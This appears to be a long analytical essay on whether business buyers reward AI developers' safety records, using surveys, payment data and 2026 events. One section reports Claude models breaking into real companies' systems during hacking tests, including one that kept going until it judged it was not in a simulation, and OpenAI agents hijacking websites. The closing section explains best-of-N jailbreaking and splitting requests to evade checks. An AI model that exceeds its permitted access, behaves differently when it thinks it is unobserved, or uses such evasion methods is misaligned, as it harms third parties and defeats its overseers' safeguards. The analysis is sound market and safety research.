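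Many of the best-known surveys come from investors in AI companies, but *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) comes from the polling company Morning Consult. In July 2026 the company asked 3,003 American managers and executives with a say in business decisions how important each of 12 factors was in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% of respondents called accuracy and quality very important. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, then legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73%. Total cost came eighth, at 52%.

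Among the companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance, and 22% gave lower cost. These answers are somewhat better evidence than the general ratings because they are about decisions the companies had already made.

"Security" is an ambiguous survey answer, because a bank that wants encryption would choose it and one that trusts the developer's character might too. In 2024 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, added to the ambiguity by combining "security and safety considerations" in a single answer. *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (Newsio, 2024) reports that Menlo surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's finding that 46% of organisations moving to a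 new model cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

Security and safety may have come first by chance, because with 600 respondents each figure is uncertain by about four percentage points. That weakens what first looks like the best survey evidence that a safety reputation wins customers. Menlo also attributed Anthropic's gains that year to model quality rather than safety, saying that some companies moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Claude became the best model available.

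In April 2025 the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed 300 executives at software companies that were building AI products. It asked them to rank their top three considerations in choosing a model, so they could not call everything important. Of the 265 who answered, 74% included accuracy and 57% included cost, according to ICONIQ's *The Builder's Playbook* (2025). Fewer chose the ability to customise the model (41%), privacy (34%), speed of response (25%), transparency (19%), computing efficiency (18%), SOC 2 reports and service guarantees (14%), open source (9%) or ease of leaving (6%). These ten figures add up to 297%, close to the 300% expected if everyone chose three answers from this list, so the developer's safety record was probably not an option. An executive who cared about it would have had to choose something else, perhaps transparency.

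A survey by Futurum, a technology research firm, did include an answer option about the supplier as a company. Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports that 52% of the 876 decision-makers surveyed chose expertise and experience with AI as a criterion for selecting a vendor, 51% chose data handling and privacy controls, 45% chose price, and only 17% chose expertise in regulatory compliance. Buyers therefore say they care about a supplier's record of competence.

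| Survey | Respondents | Most common answers | Closest answer to a developer's safety record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menlo, 2024 | 600 IT decision-makers | Security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42% | Security and safety |
| ICONIQ, April 2025 | 265 executives at software companies | Accuracy 74%, cost 57%, customisation 41% | Transparency, 19% |
| Futurum, released June 2025 | 876 decision-makers | AI expertise 52%, data handling and privacy 51%, price 45% | AI expertise |
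| Morning Consult, July 2026 | 500 decision-makers at companies with 5,000 or more employees | Accuracy 78%, security and privacy 75%, legal and compliance 73% | Security and privacy |

Cost's rank depends heavily on the question and on who answers it. Cost came second when ICONIQ made respondents choose three considerations, and eighth when Morning Consult let its respondents rate every factor as very important. Software companies also have a special reason to worry about cost, because they pay for every token their customers use. ICONIQ's next survey, *2026 State of AI* (2026), again puts reliability and accuracy first and cost second.

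Futurum surveyed 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026 about the challenges of adopting AI, not their reasons for choosing a supplier. The most common answers were reliability and hallucinations (55%) and privacy and security (53%), according to Futurum's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. The figures may be unreliable because a language model wrote the article and no editor reviewed it. They suggest that buyers worry about failures that alignment research might reduce, but buyers can address that worry by testing the model.

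Interviews show more clearly when a supplier's name matters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, interviewed more than two dozen buyers and surveyed 100 chief information officers. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy in choosing a model. One buyer said that every model was now good enough for most tasks, so price mattered more. The hospital in the earlier example behaved the same way once all three developers met its standard. But companies usually preferred leading models with well-known brands for applications that were highly visible or where performance was critical.

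That preference fits the idea that buyers rely on reputation when failure would be expensive, but the brand the information officers had in mind may have had little to do with safety. Many of them said they had bought ChatGPT for their companies because employees loved it and knew the name.

### Market shares according to rival investors

Investors also disagree about which developer is ahead. Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 and combined their answers with public financial figures. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) used these data in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* to estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to models, up from 24% in 2024 and 12% in 2023. OpenAI received 27% and Google 21%.

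Two months later, Andreessen Horowitz published a survey of 100 executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. They found that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's.

Each investor's survey thus ranked the company it had invested in first, but differences in the samples probably explain much of the gap. Andreessen Horowitz drew its respondents from an expert network rather than a random sample and left out AI coding startups, which buy a lot of Claude, while Menlo included startups. Morning Consult's figures for the largest American companies are closer to Andreessen Horowitz's. ChatGPT Enterprise was approved or in use at 44% of those companies and Claude at 20%, though Microsoft's Copilot,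 at 73%, now includes Claude for many customers.

The two investors do agree that Anthropic grew because its models performed well. Menlo credited its lead in programming, where it estimated Anthropic's share at 54%. Andreessen Horowitz noted that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its newest and most capable models. Menlo would profit from any explanation that flattered Anthropic, so its financial interest doesn't explain why it chose performance.

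In a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, Menlo Ventures (2025) also found that 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer during the past year, 23% had changed nothing and 11% had switched developers. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude Sonnet 4, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. Firms that upgrade this quickly have little time to study a new model's safety report. They may not care what the report contains, or they may trust the developer to have done the work, and the survey doesn't show which.

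### How Ramp counts paying firms

Payment records don't depend on what people are willing to tell a pollster. Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and bill-paying software, identifies AI purchases from the merchant names and individual items on receipts and invoices. Ramp (2026) counts a firm as a developer's customer in any month it pays that developer anything. The sample has grown from about 30,000 American businesses in early 2025 to more than 85,000.

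The main index measures how many firms pay, not how much they pay, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out. If 60 small firms each paid Anthropic $20 a month and 40 large ones each paid OpenAI $1 million, Anthropic would lead the index while receiving almost none of the money. A payment also doesn't prove that anyone used the product.

Ramp's data leave out free tools and subscriptions that employees buy for themselves. They also undercount Google, because many firms get Gemini as part of a larger office package, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). The data may also miss Claude purchases made through Amazon or another cloud company unless the bill names the model. Sales through cloud companies bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

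An OpenAI spokesperson also objected, in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, that the company's large business deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". That is only partly fair, because most of the money that passes through Ramp pays invoices. Many large companies don't use Ramp, which is a more serious problem. Ramp acknowledges that its customers tend to be fast-growing and keen on technology, although software startups make up less than 10% of them. It also has a commercial interest in good relations with the developers, since it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as partners for its data.

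*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's finding that 55.9% of its businesses paid for AI in September 2026 with a representative US Census Bureau survey, which found that 19.8% of American businesses had used it in a two-week period ending in May. The two figures cover different firms and measure different things, but Ramp's percentages clearly don't describe the average American business.

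Spending is far more concentrated than the index suggests. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), Ramp's economist reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Spending data therefore mostly reflect what programmers at a small number of firms prefer, and are weak evidence about hospitals or ordinary banks.

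### Why Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In April 2025, 7.9% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and about 32% paid OpenAI. A year later Anthropic was ahead and has stayed ahead since.

| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 7.9% | About 32% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | 43.5% | 39.5% |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
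| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The jump in the spring of 2026 looks suspicious. The June figures imply that both companies gained about seven percentage points in May alone, just after OpenAI had lost nearly three. Ramp's sample was growing at the time, and a change in the sample or in how Ramp identified payments could have raised both figures. The gap between the two companies, which was 2.1 points in April and 4.2 in October, is probably more reliable.

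VentureBeat (2026) attributes much of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code. Kharazian's related explanation is that engineers and AI enthusiasts adopted Claude early and then brought it into the mainstream. By February 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time.

Both explanations fit the concentration of spending in engineering teams, and both affect who could have rewarded a safety reputation. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users, nearly four times the rate for ordinary software. When a programmer has been using Claude Code for months before the company signs a contract, the risk staff can still block the purchase, but the programmer chose the product, so Anthropic's safety record would have had to impress the programmer to affect that choice.

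Firms kept signing up with Anthropic despite problems with price and reliability. When it took the lead in April, it was struggling with outages, and OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply, according to Ramp. Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool. If the products really were equivalent, Anthropic was earning a price premium.

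Kharazian thinks the reason may be partly cultural. According to VentureBeat, he wondered whether the choice of model was becoming "a signal of identity as much as a choice of technology", after users rallied to Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. Among people with spending data, he comes closest to saying that Anthropic's reputation helps it sell to businesses.

But the suggestion depends on Claude Code and Codex being equally good, and Kharazian bases that on benchmarks and general impressions. Programmers may notice differences in daily work that benchmarks miss, or may not want to change tools they know well. Also, by Menlo's estimate, Anthropic's share of spending more than tripled between 2023 and late 2025, before the dispute, so the dispute can't explain most of Anthropic's rise, though it might explain some of the increase in March 2026.

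Events since the summer favour the view that firms choose a model for the product itself. OpenAI began to grow faster than Anthropic in the third quarter. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that Kharazian linked this to OpenAI's appeal to developers, while cost and data storage terms held back Claude Fable. In October, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, raised its share of paying businesses by 2.2 points to 6.3%. Kharazian attributes its rise to good programming tools and a popular AI agent, and thinks it could repeat Anthropic's success. If he is right, a developer can succeed as Anthropic did without having Anthropic's reputation for safety.

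Spending on tokens changes faster than the number of paying firms. Ramp tracks it among businesses that use its software for managing token costs, an unrepresentative group. Anthropic's share of their spending rose from 51.3% in the last full week of September to 60.5% four weeks later. Over the same period, OpenAI's share of the tokens fell from 40.2% to 37.2%, even though its average price per token fell by 42%. This is weak evidence that customers cared little about price, because an average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models. Kharazian's figures for October as a whole also show spending on OpenAI growing slightly faster than spending on Anthropic, so the month's conflicting data can't settle what customers were responding to.

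Most firms can buy from more than one developer. Ramp found that 52% of businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI pay both, and Andreessen Horowitz found that 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three families of models. A firm could therefore reward a developer for its safety record by giving it the most sensitive work while still paying its rivals, and counts of paying firms would not show this.

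### What buyers will pay for

Economists have studied demand for models mainly through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to models from many developers. Switching there is technically easy, so choices should reflect preferences more closely than at a company with a long contract. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models gained users quickly and that their use levelled off within weeks. Some new models mainly took users from competitors, while others mainly attracted new users. Many applications used several models at once. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for developers to keep some power over prices.

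*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, found that demand responded only weakly to price overall. Many users would pay more for quality, capabilities or stability. But an expensive model may have many users because it is better or because they trust its developer, and the study can't show which.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes data from May to September 2025, when closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, about eight times the $0.23 for open models, which anyone can download and run. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. The remaining 10% may be worth the higher price for hard tasks, and some customers probably stayed with closed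 models out of habit. A safety reputation could also have contributed, but the 80% included closed models from less cautious developers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows in theory how customers could pay for safety without rewarding reputation. In the paper, a firm's profit falls when an AI model's unsafe behaviour causes losses. The firm can reduce those losses by training the AI model further itself or by paying the developer for more safety training. The paper assumes that accidents don't damage the developer's reputation, so its results can't be used to estimate what a reputation is worth.

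The experiment that comes closest to testing the value of a developer's safety record involved consumers. In June 2026, Zou asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between imaginary subscription plans six times each (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). The plans varied in price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the developer trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

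Zou estimated the dollar value of each feature by dividing its effect on the chance that someone would pick a plan by the effect of an extra dollar of price. Users most valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, at $11.20 a month, and they valued such protections more for sensitive tasks. These are product features that a contract can promise, and nobody in the experiment actually paid.

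Zou also asked people which assistants they trusted. Of those who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Among Claude's own users, the figure was 76%. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use, not reputation, but the figure could also be higher among users because people who already trust Claude are more likely to try it. Anthropic, the developer best known for safety, had no advantage in trust among consumers who hadn't used Claude, although professional buyers may know more about the company.

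*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports another experiment, this one with money at stake. Its 610 participants used a simulated online shop that offered AI personalisation, then stated how much they would pay for a label revealing whether future AI systems had data security problems. On average, they offered slightly more than the label's theoretical value to them. This suggests that people will pay for product-level assurance, since the label was always accurate and concerned the system itself.

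No published experiment appears to have varied a developer's safety record while keeping the product the same. Zou's method would need only small changes to do this. A researcher could recruit people who buy software for banks and add a feature to the imaginary offers, such as whether outside evaluators had confirmed that the developer kept its safety commitments. This would produce the first dollar estimate of what business buyers say a safety record is worth.

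### Cheap Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are a hard test of whether a developer's safety reputation affects which model firms choose. Developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their trained models, which firms can run on their own computers. American buyers know little about how carefully these companies work, and politicians warn against them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting such models anyway because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs called this a security risk and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

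Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Menlo estimated in late 2025 that Chinese open models accounted for only 1% of American businesses' use of models through programming interfaces, though it also reported that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses payments to model-serving platforms, which run open models for customers, as a rough measure. It reports that 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform in June 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Software companies use open models much more. SaaStr (2026) reports that in ICONIQ's survey from the second quarter of 2026, open models from all countries had reached 40% of the market for AI applications.

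The change on OpenRouter was larger still. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23% of its tokens, although their total was still rising. Token share exaggerates the loss of revenue. If all the other tokens went to open models and prices were the same as in 2025, the four developers would still have received about 71% of the money. Even so, they lost their lead in tokens in about a year, among customers who could switch easily and had a much cheaper alternative.

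The main reply is that a firm can use a Chinese model without depending on the Chinese company. If the firm runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba doesn't receive messages from the firm's customers and can't change the firm's copy of the model. The firm therefore doesn't need to trust Alibaba as much as a Claude customer needs to trust Anthropic. It also avoids the control that puts some buyers off careful developers, who can refuse requests, monitor use and withhold models.

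Running a model on a firm's own computers doesn't remove flaws that entered it during training. A hidden trigger like those in Anthropic's sleeper agent research would work just as well there. A developer's care should matter most for such flaws, because the customer can't easily find them. Firms that run these models themselves either think the danger is small, rely on their own tests and limits, or haven't considered it.

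Buyers seem to worry more about where their data goes than about how carefully a model was trained. Menlo found in 2025 that businesses were reluctant to use APIs run by Chinese companies, and in September 2026 only 0.3% of businesses on Ramp paid DeepSeek directly. Running a downloaded model outside the developer's service protects the data but doesn't change how carefully the developer trained the model. If firms accept the model but avoid the developer's service, they probably object mainly to the data risk.

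Large companies' caution towards Chinese models is also poor evidence that they pay for a safety reputation. Menlo pointed to weaker performance and the difficulty of running open models. In addition, 77% of companies surveyed by Deloitte (2026) said that where AI was developed was a key factor in choosing technology. A firm could refuse a Chinese model because of its origin without preferring the more careful of two American developers.

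Many firms use both kinds of model. Among businesses that paid for model-serving platforms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. Companies in ICONIQ's network described sorting work by difficulty, sending most of it to smaller or specially trained models and only the most complex tasks to frontier models. A firm that wanted to pay for a developer's care would also sort work by how much damage a mistake could do, and give the riskiest work to the developer it trusted most.

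## Whether customers react when a developer's safety record changes

A firm that gives its riskiest work to the developer it trusts most has to reconsider that choice when the developer's safety record changes. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety commitment, disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems, and delayed training its next model. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. None of these events changed the models already on sale. If customers pay for a safety reputation, a developer's sales should have fallen after bad news about its record and risen after good news.

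### How large a reaction the data could reveal

Ramp's monthly count of businesses that pay each developer is the most detailed public record to compare with these dates, but a small reaction would not show up in it. In August 2026, 43.5% of the businesses Ramp tracks paid Anthropic. If one in 50 of those customers had left over a scandal, the share would have fallen by about 0.9 points. Anthropic's monthly gains between July and October ranged from 0.25 to 1.1 points, so nobody could have distinguished that loss from ordinary variation. Losing one customer in ten would have lowered the share by more than four points, which would have been obvious.

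Ramp's revisions add to the uncertainty. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* first put the August share at 43.8%, a gain of 0.34 points, but the later correction was about as large as the gain.

The count can also miss big changes in spending. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose 35% in part of a quarter, according to Financial Times figures that Willison quotes. Yet Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by only 0.23 percentage points in July. The extra revenue may have come from consumers and from businesses that already paid OpenAI.

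The revenue figures suggest that customers can respond to a better product within weeks. If safety news mattered nearly as much to them, it would probably have some visible effect on revenue too.

### The policy revision of February 2026

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy barred the company from training more capable models without proven safety measures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that restriction with published safety plans and risk reports, according to TechTarget. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The restriction concerned future models, so removing it did not alter the Claude models customers were already using.

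Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Eadicicco and Goldman that the biggest near-term consequence would likely be how clients and potential customers valued and trusted Anthropic. The share of businesses paying Anthropic kept rising, from 19.5% in January (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026) to 24.4% in February and 30.6% in March, a record monthly gain (Ramp, *What drives AI adoption?*). Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to the German stock analysis *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

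Customers who cared about the old promise were evidently too few to stop this growth, though they could still have slowed it. Three days after the revision, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic because the company would not drop its limits on weapons and surveillance. A buyer who read about Anthropic that week may therefore have thought it more principled than before.

Anthropic was also short of computing power. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes the company as turning away revenue because it could not serve everyone who wanted Claude. Suppose a developer can serve 100 customers and 120 want to buy. If ten of the 120 lose interest because the developer broke a promise, it still sells to 100, and its sales figures don't change.

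Some customers may even have liked the change. TechTarget calls faster releases good news for firms that want the most capable AI, but adds that less testing by the developer means more risk for those firms. Eadicicco and Goldman compare Anthropic to Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, which began letting its sellers use manufacturers in 2013. The decision upset people who had valued the old rule, but Etsy grew to roughly eight million active sellers. Unlike Etsy's change, which immediately offered shoppers more goods, Anthropic's gave customers nothing new at first.

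The advisers TechTarget interviewed mostly told buyers to stop relying on any developer's promises. Kate O'Neill of the consultancy KO Insights expects companies' values to be "stress-tested by power, procurement leverage, regulatory swings and geopolitics". None of those quoted described a client leaving over the revision. A buyer who took their advice would have trusted both OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments less, so Anthropic would have lost part of its advantage over OpenAI without losing the customer.

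### The security incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during tests of their hacking ability. A partner that ran the tests had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Bénin Web TV's *Claude : Anthropic révèle un quatrième incident de cybersécurité impliquant Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that one model took credentials and data from a company's live database. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before it was automatically removed about an hour later. A third searched thousands of targets, broke into one application, and stopped when it concluded that it was no longer in a simulation.

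The test versions lacked some of the safeguards on the models Anthropic sells. But on 31 August the company attributed the incidents partly to the models' behaviour, including a tendency to keep pursuing a goal despite signs that the systems were real. That tendency matters directly to a bank that lets Claude act on its computers. The news was therefore more relevant to the product than the February revision was, and a customer might have left because of it without caring about Anthropic's reputation.

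On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed because its review of 141,006 test sessions had left out some sessions. It hired METR to investigate, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) covers both the company's response and its launch of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the monitoring system that lets customers keep their own data.

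In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says that model failures could damage businesses' trust, and that Anthropic should have more to say about them than almost any other developer because safety is central to its brand.

| Month in 2026 | Safety news | Other events | Change in share paying Anthropic | Change in share paying OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
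| July | Anthropic discloses three incidents on the 30th | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | +1.1 points | +0.23 points |
| August | Anthropic explains the incidents on the 31st | Both companies cut prices; summer holidays | +0.34 | +0.09 |
| September | Fourth Anthropic incident; an OpenAI incident comes to light; a public resignation at Anthropic | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.25 | +1.12 |
| October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Anthropic releases the cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 | +1.1 | 0 |

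Anthropic's growth slowed after the July disclosure, as we would expect if customers valued a developer's safety reputation. But OpenAI's growth also slowed, and Ramp attributes the weak August spending to price cuts, cheaper models and engineers' holidays.

September is harder to reconcile with the reputation view. Early that month, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose it. Yet OpenAI's gain was more than four times Anthropic's, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, a difference of about 740 firms in a sample of about 85,000 businesses. Flammer's finding about accounting scandals suggests that OpenAI should have suffered more than Anthropic, which had reported its own incidents.

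In a different kind of incident in October, AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic said the intruders reached some sales, personnel and IT systems but not customers' messages or the models (Sabah, *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!*, 2026). Vendor reviews cover breaches like this, so a customer reaction would mainly show demand for product-level assurance. The news came out on 28 October, too late to affect that month's figures much.

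### Resignations and dismissals

Staff who leave in protest can be a better source than a safety report, because they have seen things a buyer can't and usually give up a good salary. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz treats Robinson's departure as part of growing public concern.

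These resignations are a poor test of whether customers react to changes in a developer's safety record. Both developers lost someone, and Coxon criticised both, so a buyer who took him seriously had no reason to move from one to the other. Anthropic's position was also changing at the time. That September, its chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). A customer might have read that as proof of Anthropic's honesty or as a warning about its products.

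OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, announced on 9 October, is a better test because it concerned one developer. OpenAI accused them of a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. No business customer appears to have said publicly that it changed supplier as a result.

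OpenAI's share of paying businesses then stayed flat in October while Anthropic's rose. Anthropic's share of token spending also rose nine points over four weeks that included the dismissals, the largest change in the direction expected if customers respond to safety reputation. But for October as a whole, Kharazian reports that token spending grew faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%).

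Product releases and a price cut could explain much of this. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, shortly before the four weeks began. In early October it released Haiku 5.5 and cut prices by 90% to match a cheap OpenAI model, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. A price cut can bring in new customers while holding down what each one spends, which roughly matches Anthropic's monthly figures.

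### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, by contrast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the delay did not affect models already on sale, and Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

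Customers have had only a few days to respond, and no sales figures cover those days. Investors responded at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on the day, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. This may not mean that investors expect customers to pay for restraint. The shares had already gained about 11% on the previous trading day, as the company's addition to the MSCI stock indexes approached, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares it contains. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions rumours of strong November revenue.

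*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that part of the news was also old, since Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Nobody outside the company can check the original schedule, and Fable 5.2 had come out on 9 November. A customer who doubted the delay, or saw no effect from it, would have no reason to buy more.

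Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, rivals become much more interested in adopting it. Amodei says only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" occurs with customers, though he has every reason to make a stronger claim if he could.

The delay will also soon become less useful as evidence of how customers react to a developer's safety record. If rivals release better models while Anthropic holds its own back, customers may leave for the better product, regardless of what they think of the delay.

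### Safety ratings and sales

Outside ratings allow a cruder comparison. In July 2025 the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and xAI a D. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how developers manage risk, also rated Anthropic highest that year, at 35%, compared with 33% for OpenAI and 18% for xAI.

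By October 2026, the number of businesses paying Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, followed the same order as the safety grades. Two unrelated rankings of three companies would match one time in six. The order was also different in January 2026, when 35.9% of Ramp's businesses paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic, although those grades were already public. SpaceXAI, whose predecessor had the lowest scores of the three, gained the most customers in October.

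Even a perfect match between safety grades and market share would be weak evidence that customers respond to safety. The graders rely heavily on what developers publish, and a company with the money and staff to document its safety work can usually build better models too. Buyers may also never have seen the grades. A lead of two percentage points in SaferAI's rating can't easily explain why Anthropic's share of paying businesses rose more than tenfold from about 4% in early 2025.

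### What silence from customers would mean

Customers may have stayed silent because they didn't care, but there are other possible reasons. For example, many may not have known of the news, just as most eBay buyers probably never saw the bad reviews. That explains the silence in February better than the silence in the autumn, when the incidents and departures were widely reported.

Contracts could delay a response, but probably not for most firms. Businesses that have signed or seen the developers' deals told Ramp that the customer usually has the stronger position and that the terms are "not particularly restrictive". Regulated firms are slower because they must first put a new supplier through a vendor review. If a bank decided in September to replace Claude, its payments might not change until the following year.

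Customers may also have thought the alternatives were no better. Rike and Buchanan report that in the same autumn both leading developers had security incidents and lost safety staff, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating both over their business practices. If buyers had concluded that all the developers were dangerous, some should have stopped paying for AI altogether. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid for AI rose by 0.62 percentage points in September and about one point in October, so if any stopped for this reason, they were too few to lower the overall share.

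Studying firms that pay two developers would be a better way to separate these explanations. Kharazian found that 16% of Ramp's businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. Such a firm can move work between the two in an afternoon, without a new contract or vendor review. Ramp could compare how these firms divided their tokens in the weeks before and after 9 October, and check whether banks and hospitals shifted more than software companies did. If these firms did not shift their usage, contracts would probably not be the reason, and a short survey could establish how many had heard the news.

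## The 2026 dispute over storing customers' data

Business customers said little in public about the resignations and dismissals of 2026, but they complained when an Anthropic safety measure changed the terms of their own service. On 9 June, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts to the two models and all their answers be stored for 30 days. Some customers, especially regulated firms, had negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic overrode this product-level assurance because it thought its safety work needed the data.

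### What the rule required

The rule applied wherever customers bought the models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. A firm with a zero-retention agreement could keep using older Claude models on the old terms. Forrester warned its clients the next day that their agreements no longer protected anything they sent to the new models, and that they couldn't opt out.

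Only organisations with zero data retention had to change anything. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that they could allow storage for one project and keep zero retention for the rest, so a bank could try Fable 5 on harmless data without exposing its customers' records. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored data. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and each access was recorded in a log they couldn't alter. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. It also promised to delete the data after 30 days, unless the company had flagged it or was legally required to keep it.

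Amazon's launch announcement, as quoted in a Hacker News post, told firms buying through Amazon that their data would leave AWS's security boundary if they agreed to storage. A bank that read this in June had reason to think AWS would no longer keep its data from Anthropic. Anthropic's help page now says that data from Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers the models, stays in AWS.

### Why checks on single requests miss some attacks

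Under zero data retention, software checks each request separately and then discards it. An attacker can exploit this by sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works, a method called best-of-N jailbreaking. If each version has a 1% chance of getting past the check, an attacker who sends 300 versions has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer keeps the earlier requests, recognises the pattern and closes the account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance falls to about 18%.

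Attackers can also split a job into questions that are each harmless on their own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Security staff ask such questions every day, so blocking each one would make the model useless to them.

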